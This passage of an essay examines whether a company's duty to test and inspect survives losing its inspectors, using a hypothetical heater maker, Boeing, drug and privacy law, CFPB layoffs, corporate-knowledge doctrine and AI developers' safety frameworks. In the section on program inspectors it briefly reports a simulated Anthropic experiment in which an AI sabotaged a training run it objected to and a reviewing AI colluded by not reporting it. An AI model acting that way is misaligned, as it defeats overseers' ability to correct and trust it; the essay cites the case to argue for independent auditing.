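But the company has to know that the chance really is 0.3%. According to The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*, the machinists' union accused Boeing of "essentially masking defects". The union claimed that Boeing pressed inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, then used the falling number of recorded faults to justify removing inspections. The union was defending its members' jobs, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Still, Kennedy's inspectors had worked under similar instructions.

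The heater company could easily mislead itself in this way. Of 1,000 batches, 20 are faulty and its inspectors catch 18. If they fix 16 of these without recording them, record the other two, and customers later report the two that got through, the company will know of only four faulty batches. That is a fault rate of 0.4%, just below the 0.44% at which inspection pays for itself. Judging by the records, the inspectors would seem a waste of money, although they were preventing $90,000 of expected harm per batch.

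The IAM union says Boeing cut thousands of inspections and later reinstated critical ones. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, spent six weeks auditing production. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), the audit listed 97 alleged rule breaches by Boeing. Staff making some parts were allowed to inspect their own work, which the FAA admitted looked like a conflict of interest. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 production staff that May, and only 47% answered favourably when asked whether their teams kept up standards under schedule pressure.

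These findings suggest that in 2024 Boeing still had trouble with competence, time and independence, all of which a company needs to rely on mechanics to get things right first time. They don't show that the 2019 plan caused the blowout. FAA officials also blamed the skills Boeing had lost during the pandemic and its difficulty training new staff.

### Whether safety staff should be separate

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers need safety staff who are independent of the people trying to release products. They start from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually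 accept a dangerous practice because nothing terrible has happened yet.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that gets stuck between departments, and outside overseers who become too friendly. They find these in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They think AI developers now face all four. For example, developers write their own safety policies, carry them out and decide whether they have complied.

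Barkett and colleagues doubt that more procedures would be enough, because organisations can follow every procedure and still drift towards disaster. They want safety staff to report to people insulated from release dates, and to be able to delay or stop a release without being overruled by the managers who want it. They also want the staff to report their findings outside the company as well as inside it.

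Their evidence is stronger on how organisations fail than on whether separate safety staff would prevent it. They chose three cases that ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations with the same weaknesses avoided one. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in five industries, but it doesn't test their remedy either. They admit that the evidence about AI developers, such as safety researchers' resignations and changes to safety policies, also fits companies that are learning from experience. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but they haven't done this yet.

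There is also a good case for keeping safety staff inside product teams. The people who build a product usually know best where it might fail, and Barkett and colleagues accept that the expertise needed to evaluate advanced AI comes from building it. A separate department may hear about problems late, or not at all. The Columbia Board criticised NASA for separating safety engineering from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineers too weak to influence the shuttle's design. Safety staff often had less information than others at meetings and weaker means of analysing it, and during Columbia's last flight they were largely silent.

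The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme combines the two approaches. The engineers who set its technical requirements are responsible for safety decisions, not only a separate office that oversees them, but those engineers are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. When the Board studied the programme, it had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board chose it as an example of success, just as Barkett and colleagues chose examples of failure, so it can't settle the argument. But it does suggest that inspectors' independence depends less on which office they work in than on who pays them and who can overrule them.

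### When the inspector is a program

Software can measure things, but it is less clear whether a company knows what its software has detected if no employee has looked. Nagel thinks Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference, because she used its services to find the restaurant, get there and return to her hotel. Presumably nobody at Google has any belief about her dinner. By contrast, she doesn't think Starbucks would know she had been there if she had paid cash for a coffee that morning, even though an employee would have met her.

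This is awkward for Jennifer Lackey's account, on which a group's beliefs depend on those of its operative members. Nagel suggests that algorithms might also count as operative members, but leaves the question open. If the heater company's program detects a leak and diverts the batch to the scrapyard, it seems natural to say that the company has judged the batch unsafe, even if nobody reads the log.

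But on Stephanie Collins's account, members have duties as well as a part in forming the group's beliefs. An inspector who notices that nobody is measuring carbon monoxide should tell the managers. A program that only reads valve sensors can't notice this, and it would make little sense to blame it. So a program might count as a member when we work out what the company believes, without having a member's duties to the company.

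DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that accountability stays with the people and institutions that use the software. A human operator knows that a bad decision may end her career, so she has a reason to be careful. Engineers can correct a program or switch it off, but it has no career to lose. He thinks this holds whether or not AI systems are conscious. Making the company liable helps only if the company puts controls in place before something goes wrong.

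Whether or not the heater company's program counts as a member, people therefore still have work to do:

- decide which faults matter and how sure the company must be before it releases a batch;
- test the program on heaters with known faults, and again whenever the design changes;
- examine batches about which the program is uncertain, which it should hold back by default;
- keep a way to stop the line that doesn't depend on the program;
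- compare its results with customers' complaints over time, and answer for the declaration that a batch is safe.

Several of these follow from DeBardeleben's rule that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves or audits it. A second program may not help if it has the same weaknesses as the first. He describes a simulated experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which an AI system sabotaged a training run it objected to, and another AI system reviewing its work shared the objection and did not report the sabotage. The production manager also shouldn't control the settings, because she may want a bonus and could get more batches out by setting the program to ignore small leaks.

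### Two verdicts on the heater company

After the split, the company has not met its duty to test new batches, so it must keep them in the warehouse. Asking the twelve former inspectors to look out for faults in their new jobs won't meet that duty. They are competent, and the one in purchasing may even see bad valves sooner. But she now works for the manager who chose the valves, has suppliers to ring and can't hold back a batch.

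The managers could make sure the company fulfils its duty without rebuilding the inspection unit. They could give two of the former inspectors enough time to test a sample from every batch, the power to stop a release and a boss with no production targets. One of the two could also collect what the other departments know. The company has no excuse for missing the cafés' November inspections, because it still employs twelve people who can do them.

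How we should judge the software depends on which faults it can detect. Suppose that 20 batches in 1,000 are faulty, as before, and that neither the inspectors nor the program rejects good batches. One version of the program has sensors for every kind of fault. A cheaper version detects bad valves but not slow leaks, which account for half of the faulty batches.

| Who or what tests the batches | Faulty batches caught | Chance of a fault after a pass | Expected harm per passed batch |
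|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve inspectors | 18 of 20 | about 0.2% | about $10,200 |
| Program with all the sensors | 19 of 20 | about 0.1% | about $5,100 |
| Program that misses slow leaks | 10 of 20 | about 1% | about $50,500 |

With all the sensors, the program does better than the inspectors, and the company can use it to meet its duty to test new batches, as long as people do the rest of the work. The cheaper version leaves the chance of a fault well above 0.44%, so if the company uses that version, it must have someone test for leaks before declaring a batch safe, even if the program has passed every batch for a year.

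Neither version can inspect the cafés' heaters, because the sensors are on the production line and the heaters left the factory long ago. The heaters may have developed faults since, so the company still has to send someone in November.

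## How the law treats required procedures after the staff have left

A law that requires product tests usually places the duty on the company that makes or sells the product, not on the employees who do the testing. The company therefore still has the duty after they leave, and a court can rule this without deciding whether companies are moral agents. Many of these laws only forbid a company with no testers left to sell untested goods, while others require it to have testers. A company can also lose some of its legal duties when it sells its business or closes down.

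### Rules that require a company to have inspectors

American drug manufacturers have separate duties to test their drugs and to employ people who can check the work. Under section 211.165 of the Food and Drug Administration's manufacturing rules, a company must test each batch of a drug in a laboratory before releasing it. This duty is conditional, because the company can also comply by not releasing the batch. Section 211.22 requires a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Section 211.25 requires enough qualified people to make each drug and supervise the work.

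A manufacturer that loses its quality control unit and keeps making drugs breaks these rules even if the drugs have no defects. The law classes a drug as "adulterated" if the manufacturer didn't follow the rules when making it, and nobody may ship an adulterated drug across state lines. Clifford similarly argued that a shipowner who convinces himself without good evidence that his ship is safe is just as guilty if it returns safely.

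The rules set no minimum size for the quality control unit. They define it as any person or part of the firm that the firm has put in charge of quality control, so one qualified person may be enough for a small manufacturer. The firm can also send samples to an outside laboratory. But if it hires a contractor to make its drugs, its own unit must still approve or reject them, so it must keep someone who can judge the results.

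European Union law gives part of a drug manufacturer's duty to an individual. The manufacturer must always have at least one "qualified person" available, who certifies each batch before release and can be suspended for neglecting the job. If that person resigns, their duty to certify future batches ends, but the manufacturer must still have a qualified person and can't release anything until it finds another.

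American courts sometimes hold managers personally responsible as well. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had left hygiene to his subordinates. The Court held that managers with the power to prevent such violations have a duty to look for them and correct them. But it added that the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible", and that a manager may argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

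The law has its own version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least when it punishes individuals. This would rarely help a manager who ships untested heaters after the inspectors have left, because he could have kept the heaters in the warehouse.

### Twitter's privacy programme

A regulator can also impose a staffing duty on one company because of what it has done. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle charges that it had targeted adverts using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to protect their accounts. A new order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Twitter to run a privacy and security programme, put qualified employees in charge of it and assess the privacy risks of new products before launching them.

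Elon Musk bought the company that October and dismissed about half of its staff within weeks. On 10 November its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer all resigned. The FTC said it was following events "with deep concern" and that companies must obey its orders. It then demanded documents and questioned former executives. Some of them testified that the departures had left nobody in charge of parts of the programme.

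In July 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk. It argued that the investigation had become excessive and biased, not that the order had lapsed because the people who ran the programme had left. A magistrate judge denied the request that November.

Some of the remaining employees helped the company comply. In late 2022, Musk wanted to give a group of journalists very wide access to Twitter's internal records. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote in a February 2024 letter to Congress that experienced security staff had feared this would expose users' private information and break the order. They instead arranged for employees to look up the records for the journalists. Stephanie Collins thinks members of a group should use their own positions to help the group meet its duties, and the security staff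 did this even though the company's owner had asked for something else.

### Duties that an agency cannot meet by doing nothing

Government agencies often have plain duties. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks and lenders to protect their customers. Among other things, Congress requires it to run a complaint hotline and database and to examine large banks. If the CFPB examined no banks, it would be breaking its duty, as the heater company would be if it missed the cafés' November inspections.

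In early 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, halted much of its work and began cutting its staff. The employees' union and several consumer groups sued. The union argued that Vought was in effect dismantling an agency Congress had created, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument in National Treasury Employees Union* (2026). On 28 March Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to rehire the people it had dismissed and make no more mass layoffs while the case went on.

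Two weeks later an appeal court relaxed her order, allowing the bureau to dismiss employees it had first assessed and found unnecessary for its statutory duties. The next week, 1,483 employees received dismissal notices. Courthouse News cited staff statements that the layoffs would eliminate nine offices doing work that Congress had required, such as helping veterans and the elderly with their finances. Judge Jackson stopped the dismissals.

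The appeal court then clarified that the official responsible for the layoffs had to determine that each office "will be able to perform any statutorily required duties" without the staff it was losing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The court also reinstated the ban on layoffs to avoid repeated disputes over whether each assessment was good enough.

Before an agency dismisses anyone, this test requires it to consider whether it could still carry out its duties afterwards. A heater company under the same rule would have to show that it could still inspect the cafés' heaters in November before it sacked its inspectors in October. The test also applies to each office separately, so a bureau with no examiners could not count its many lawyers instead unless they could do the examiners' work.

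In March 2026 the government asked the appeal court to let the bureau carry out a new plan. The plan appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal, for a Limited Remand* (2026), and would cut the staff by more than half:

| Part of the bureau | Some of what Congress requires | Staff in March 2026 | Staff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Examine large banks and some other lenders, according to risk | 276 | 75 |
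| Consumer response | Run a complaints hotline, website and database, and reply in good time | 116 | 81 |
| Financial education | Help consumers make better decisions, and report to Congress | 11 | 9 |
| Minority and women inclusion | Prepare an annual report and monitor diversity | 14 | 2 |
| Whole bureau | | 1,174 | 556 |

The government argued that these 556 people could do everything the law requires. Much of the complaints system is automatic, and contractors could help with the rest. The deputy director would also serve as the student loan ombudsman, a role the law requires the bureau to fill. The deputy director, who wrote the plan, thought one person could handle the diversity office's statutory duties and kept a second "for cushion".

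The government also relied on the acting director's legal power to decide how many people the bureau employs. It said that courts have traditionally let agencies manage their internal affairs, and that voters had elected a president who wanted a smaller government.

The plan for bank examinations shows why it matters what counts as meeting a duty. Congress requires the bureau to examine companies according to risk but doesn't set a number. The bureau carried out 107 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026, with most of the reduction among non-bank lenders. The plan says teams used to have eight examiners and spend eight weeks at each company. At that rate, 64 examinations would take 4,096 examiner-weeks, and 75 examiners could supply only 3,900 even if they worked every week of the year.

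The plan therefore works only if each examination becomes smaller, and the government said it would. Examiners would arrive with specific questions, and only the most experienced would stay. This could be a sensible way to use fewer people, as the better tool was for Boeing. But if an agency can make each examination as small as it likes, it can meet any duty to examine, however few staff it has. To give the duty any effect, a judge has to decide how small an examination can be and still do what Congress wanted.

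In August 2025, an appeal panel ruled two to one for the government. Weinberger (2026), in *CFPB Shutdown Hearing Probes Courts’ Sway Over Trump-Era Firings*, reports that the majority thought both that Judge Jackson lacked the authority to issue her order and that Vought's plans were not the sort of final decision that people can challenge in court. The third judge thought the order was needed to keep things as they were until the courts had decided whether the layoffs were legal. In December, the full appeal court agreed to hear the case again, which cancelled the panel's ruling.

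The panel's majority disagreed with Judge Jackson about who could sue and over what. It did not say that the bureau's duties would end when its staff left, and the government has accepted throughout that the duties remain. But a legal duty gives the public little protection if nobody can enforce it in court.

On 19 June 2026 the full court refused to let the bureau begin the new layoffs immediately, Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026) reports. It sent the plan back to Judge Jackson to decide whether her order should change. She hasn't decided, and on 10 July she paused that part of the case at both sides' request so that a new director could first review the plan. Her ban on mass layoffs stays in force in the meantime, and both sides must report back in January 2027 if the Senate has not confirmed a director by then, according to the National Law Review's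 *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). The Senate had not yet voted on the nominee at the time of the latest report, the National Law Review's *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*.

### Inability as an excuse for an agency

In its March motion, the government also claimed that the CFPB could not afford to obey Judge Jackson's order. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds the bureau, and in 2025 Congress cut the amount the bureau could draw from it. The new limit for 2026 was $466.8 million, and the bureau said it needed $677.5 million to comply. It expected its savings to run out in the last quarter of 2026. The plan called it "mathematically impossible" to obey the law without cutting staff.

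By July the bureau's chief financial officer had told the court that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely, as long as its spending grew no faster than a standard measure of labour costs. He attributed this to savings, greater efficiency and the departure of some employees. The bureau may have had good reasons for its earlier forecast, but if the court had accepted the claim of impossibility in March, it would have allowed more than 600 dismissals that turned out to be financially unnecessary.

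The acting director had also declined to ask the Federal Reserve for money. Government lawyers had advised him that the bureau could be funded only from the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve was making losses at the time. On 25 September 2026 a federal court in Oregon ruled that his refusal was unlawful and violated the constitutional separation of powers. It was the third court to reject the lawyers' reading, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). If the refusal had been lawful, an official could easily have left the bureau unable to do its work by not requesting money.

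The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped much of its work while it still had most of its staff. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the bureau's inspector general, the Federal Reserve OIG, found that attempts to cut staff had a limited effect on operations because court orders stopped them, but that orders to stop work left employees temporarily doing no enforcement or supervision.

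The bureau's staff fell by 39% between January 2025 and July 2026, from 1,748 to 1,069, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information. It also reports that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations, saying they didn't fit its new priorities. The newsletter is strongly critical of the bureau's leadership, and its figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Judge Jackson's ban on layoffs kept most of the bureau's examiners in their jobs but could not by itself make the bureau examine anyone. This left the bureau in much the same position as the heater company after the split.

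Congress can also protect an agency's ability to do its job. After the failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled that the department's plan to halve FEMA's staff was unlawful. She wrote that the figure seemed "pulled from thin air", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). The department had never carried out the full cut, and she told the two sides to discuss a remedy. Under a law like this, a court can rule against staff cuts before a disaster shows whether the remaining staff can cope.

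### What directors owe the company

A company's directors have a separate duty to make sure they hear about serious problems. They owe this duty to the company, not to its customers. If they fail, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Most of the important cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered.

In the *Caremark* decision of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors can't just wait for someone to bring them bad news. *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2026) describes three ways directors can fail. They may never set up a system for reporting on the company's main legal risks, they may ignore the warnings from such a system, or they may knowingly approve a plan to make money by breaking the rules. In each case the shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than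 showing the directors made a mistake.

Almost nobody won such a case until 2019. Blue Bell, an American company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had no evidence linking the directors to the outbreak. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the absence of any board discussion of listeria was itself a sign that the directors had not tried to oversee food safety. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with food regulators and inspections, but that didn't show that the board had made any effort itself.

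A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The directors said there was no sign anyone had warned them about the aircraft at the time. The judge let the case proceed, partly because the lack of warnings suggested they had set up no proper way to receive any. The case then settled for about $240 million.

These decisions matter to a company that has lost its inspectors, because the board stops hearing about failures when nobody is testing. A heater company's board that used to hear of three failed batches a month might hear of none after the inspectors leave. Directors who took this as a sign that the heaters had improved would be in trouble under *Marchand*, since the risk of dangerous heaters is as central to their business as the risk of listeria is to an ice-cream maker's. It would be risky for the same reason to fill a board with people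 who know nothing about the danger, as Jennifer Nagel's imaginary tobacco company does. Hill and Shapira say that directors can no longer plead ignorance of their company's central risks.

The duty doesn't require the company to have any particular number of inspectors, and courts generally leave directors free to make bad business decisions in good faith. If the heater company's board discussed the dismissals, hired a cheap laboratory and asked for monthly reports, its members would probably be safe from a suit even if the laboratory turned out to be useless, though the company would still have broken its own duty to test.

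Hill and Shapira also point out that shareholders' interests can differ from the public's, since shareholders sometimes profit from bad behaviour. When a suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, not to anyone its products have hurt. Directors hardly ever pay with their own money. Hill and Shapira cite a study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had done so. They think the suits work mainly through settlements, bad publicity and the warnings law firms send clients afterwards.

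Such a lawsuit may also have become harder to win. Boeing's shareholders relied on more than 44,000 internal documents, but a March 2025 change to Delaware law may make informal messages harder to obtain. If the heater company's managers agreed by text message not to tell the board that the inspectors had gone, shareholders might now struggle to find out.

### What a company knows when no employee knows it

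A duty to test doesn't depend on what anyone at the company knows, but many crimes require knowledge. American courts usually treat a company as knowing something only if at least one employee knows all of it. Under this rule, the heater company doesn't count as knowing which batches are dangerous, because after the split no employee has seen both the supplier's warning in purchasing and the list of batches in design.

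In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court took a different approach. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer withdrew more than that 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't report these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

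The appeal court upheld the bank's conviction and accepted that its employees' knowledge could be added together. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small pieces, so a company could otherwise avoid liability by making sure that nobody saw the whole. The court also found evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, so the bank might have lost even without this reasoning. Few courts have relied on it since.

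In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Mihailis Diamantis (2019) thinks that courts ignore the difference between information and knowledge. He asks readers to imagine receiving $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, and then asks if they have at least five dollars. They have all the information they need, but most of them won't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. He objects to the rule that one employee must know everything, because a company can then protect itself by spreading information thinly among its staff. He also objects to the rule that a company knows whatever its employees know between them, because prosecutors can then accuse it of knowingly doing wrong when it was only careless with its information.

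He proposes asking instead how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and whether similar companies would have done it. At the heater company, somebody could match the supplier's warning to the list of batches in an afternoon, and any competent manufacturer would have done so. On this test, the company knows which batches are dangerous. It probably wouldn't know if the clues were scattered through ten years of complaints in six languages.

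This is better than adding up what everybody knows, because it takes account of what a company could reasonably do with its information. Companies also gain less by keeping departments apart. But it can't help much if the company has no information to put together. If nobody has tested a batch and no supplier has sent a warning, there may be no evidence in any department that the valves are cracked.

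A prosecutor might then turn to wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must deliberately avoid confirming it. Managers who sack the inspectors because they expect bad results from the next batch could meet this definition. Managers who sack them only to save money, or whose inspectors resign, probably don't. Even a manager who knows that 2% of batches have a faulty valve doesn't believe that the next batch very probably has one.

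Laws that punish a company only for wrongdoing it knew about can leave it better off if it loses its inspectors. Diamantis notes that the internal checks that help a company prevent crimes can also produce the knowledge that makes it guilty of them. A rule that requires a test before each release removes this advantage. The prosecutor has to show only that the company released a batch without testing it, which is usually easy when the company has no testing staff left.

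### When the business is sold

The General Motors case shows what can happen to a company's duties when it sells its business. Some of its cars had a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch but kept the old part number, which later made it hard for the company's investigators to work out why older cars were failing.

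General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009, before it had recalled any cars for the fault. A month later it sold most of its business to a new company, which took the same name. The old company continued under a different name to pay what it could of its debts. The bankruptcy court approved the sale "free and clear" of most claims against the old company, which is common in bankruptcy because buyers will pay more for a business without them.

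The new company did accept responsibility for later accidents involving the old company's cars, and for the reports and recalls that federal safety law requires. It began to recall cars over the switch in February 2014. The following year it agreed to pay $900 million to end a criminal investigation into its failure to deal with the defect. Diamantis says people have blamed the defect for more than 120 deaths.

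Owners also sued the new company over accidents before the sale and over the lost value of their cars. The company replied that it had bought the business free of such claims. In 2016 a federal appeal court rejected this defence for owners of cars with the faulty switch. It found that the old company knew or should have known about the switch before the sale but hadn't told these owners, who therefore lost the chance to object. The court also held that the sale order didn't protect the new company from claims about its own behaviour.

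The new company could not use the sale to escape liability for what the old one had concealed, but this depended on whether the owners had been notified. If the old company had written to every owner in 2009 to explain the defect, the owners would have known that their cars were dangerous, and the new company might well have been free of many of these claims.

Outside bankruptcy, whether a buyer takes on a company's duties depends mostly on the form of the sale, under rules lawyers call successor liability. If someone buys the heater company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps all its duties, including its promise to the cafés. If the company merges into another, the surviving company takes over its duties. But a buyer who takes only the heater company's factory, stock and brand usually doesn't take on its liabilities. American courts make exceptions if the buyer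 agreed to take them on, if the sale was really a merger or a fraud on the people the seller owed, or if the buyer is just the old company under a new name.

A buyer must still obey the safety laws that apply to anyone who sells heaters, so it can't ship the untested batches in the warehouse if the law requires a test. The cafés have less protection, because a buyer that takes only the assets and does not agree to honour their contract usually owes them no inspection. In many American states it could still have a duty to warn them if it knows their heaters are dangerous and has some continuing dealings with them, such as supplying spare parts.

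### Bankruptcy and dissolution

A bankrupt company often has no money to pay staff, and anything it spends on safety duties leaves less for its creditors. In the United States, a court-appointed trustee may take over the company's property and can normally abandon anything that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), which involved a bankrupt waste company that had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. When the trustee abandoned one of the company's sites, the guards left and the fire-suppression system was shut down.

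The Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law that protects the public from a known danger. The case resembles that of the empty heater company, because the people who kept the site safe had gone and the business had no money to replace them. The trustee had to consider the danger before abandoning the property, although he had never worked for the business. Later courts have disagreed about how serious the danger must be.

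The cafés' promised inspections would fare worse in bankruptcy. A trustee can refuse to carry out a contract that has become a burden, which leaves the other side with a claim for damages instead of the promised service. The cafés would join the company's other creditors and would probably get only a small part of what the inspections were worth.

A company can also cease to exist. In Delaware, a dissolved company normally continues for three years so that it can settle its affairs and people can sue it. It can't carry on its ordinary business during that time. A court can appoint someone to deal with any remaining property. After this process, there is usually no company left with a duty to carry out a test.

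Even dissolution may not be final. In Britain, an injured person can ask a court to restore a dissolved company to the register to sue it, and there is no fixed time limit on the request itself. People usually do this to claim from the company's insurer. If carbon monoxide from one of the cafés' heaters made a customer ill, she could ask for the company to be restored so that she could claim compensation for the missed inspection, but the company would still have no staff to carry out further inspections.

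## What AI developers are bound to test, and who is bound

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, much as the heater company tests its heaters for leaks. For example, they test whether a model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do at each level. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

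The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some governments now require something similar by law. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with laws in the European Union, California and New York. The EU entry covers the AI Act and a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act.

| | Before release | Who must comply | Staff | After a failure |
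|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Test for three kinds of dangerous capability, and add safeguards if the model reaches the "High" level | OpenAI, whose leaders decide after advice from an internal safety group | No minimum | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Assess the risks, and publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Anthropic, whose chief executive and a designated officer decide | The officer oversees "sufficient resources" | Anthropic investigates, and tells its board about serious breaches |
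| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce the most serious risks | The company that provides the model | Under the code, enough people, money and computing power for the risks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework, and publish a summary of its risk assessments | The company, if it is large enough | No minimum | Up to $1 million per violation |
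| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The company, if it is large enough | No minimum | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cyber attacks. No post title on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 announces a new version.

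Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

### The company owes the tests

The laws in the table place their duties on the developer, not on its testers. California's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that trains the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York now uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained such a model, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company is a person in law, so a developer that loses its testers is still bound, as the heater company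 would be.

Anthropic's policy also gives tasks to particular people. Internal experts assess the risks and write a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

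Anthropic has promised to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, so if the officer resigns it must appoint another, just as a European drug manufacturer must replace its qualified person. Read literally, its policy also requires the people who assess the risks to be internal, though Anthropic hasn't promised to keep any particular number of experts. It would therefore have to change its policy before it could replace all these people with an outside organisation, whereas the heater company could replace its whole inspection unit with an outside laboratory.

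OpenAI's leaders base their decisions on reports about a model's capabilities and its safeguards, according to The Decoder. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework similarly requires a governance body to approve the safety argument before the general release of any model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Either company can change who does the testing without changing what it has promised, so reorganising OpenAI's safety teams doesn't by itself alter the company's commitments.

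### When holding a model back is not enough

A developer can meet most of these duties by not releasing the model, so they are conditional. But an unreleased model is more dangerous than an unsold heater in a warehouse, because someone could steal it and the developer's own staff may already be using it.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model if tests had shown it was far enough from the dangerous levels, or if Anthropic had added stronger safeguards and tested it again. A company with no testers might have struggled to meet either condition, even for a model it never released. An AI developer's conditional duty should therefore be to test a model or else neither release it nor rely on it internally, and to protect it from theft in the meantime.

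Some duties fall due even if a developer releases nothing new. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. California requires large developers to update their frameworks every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to ZwillGen (2025). If everyone who could assess the risks had left, a developer couldn't meet these duties by holding back its next model.

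### Whether a developer must keep testers

The EU's code of practice comes closest to the American drug rules, which require enough qualified staff to do the work. A developer that signs the code agrees to give people at different levels of the company clear responsibilities and suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models. A developer that hasn't signed the code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

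The code also normally requires developers to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. A developer that starts looking early and still can't find anyone qualified may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This seems the right way to treat a missing test, because being unable to find an evaluator may excuse a developer for not having one, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

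California has no rule on staff numbers. It requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal arrangements that ensure the developer carries out its safety procedures, but the developer chooses those arrangements. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources", which the policy doesn't define. If half the experts left, the officer could say the other half were sufficient, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

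Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable. It would also be easy to check, because an outsider who can't judge whether a test for biological weapons is any good can still see that a team has shrunk from 20 people to 3. The staffing minimum would need revising as software took over more of the work, and a company could meet it by hiring people who know nothing about testing.

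Anthropic also promises to pay an outside party to review, about once a year, whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer would probably notice if nobody had assessed a model. But the review doesn't cover how well the procedures worked, so it might not catch the equivalent of the van driver who ticks a box for every batch.

### What gives a self-imposed duty its force

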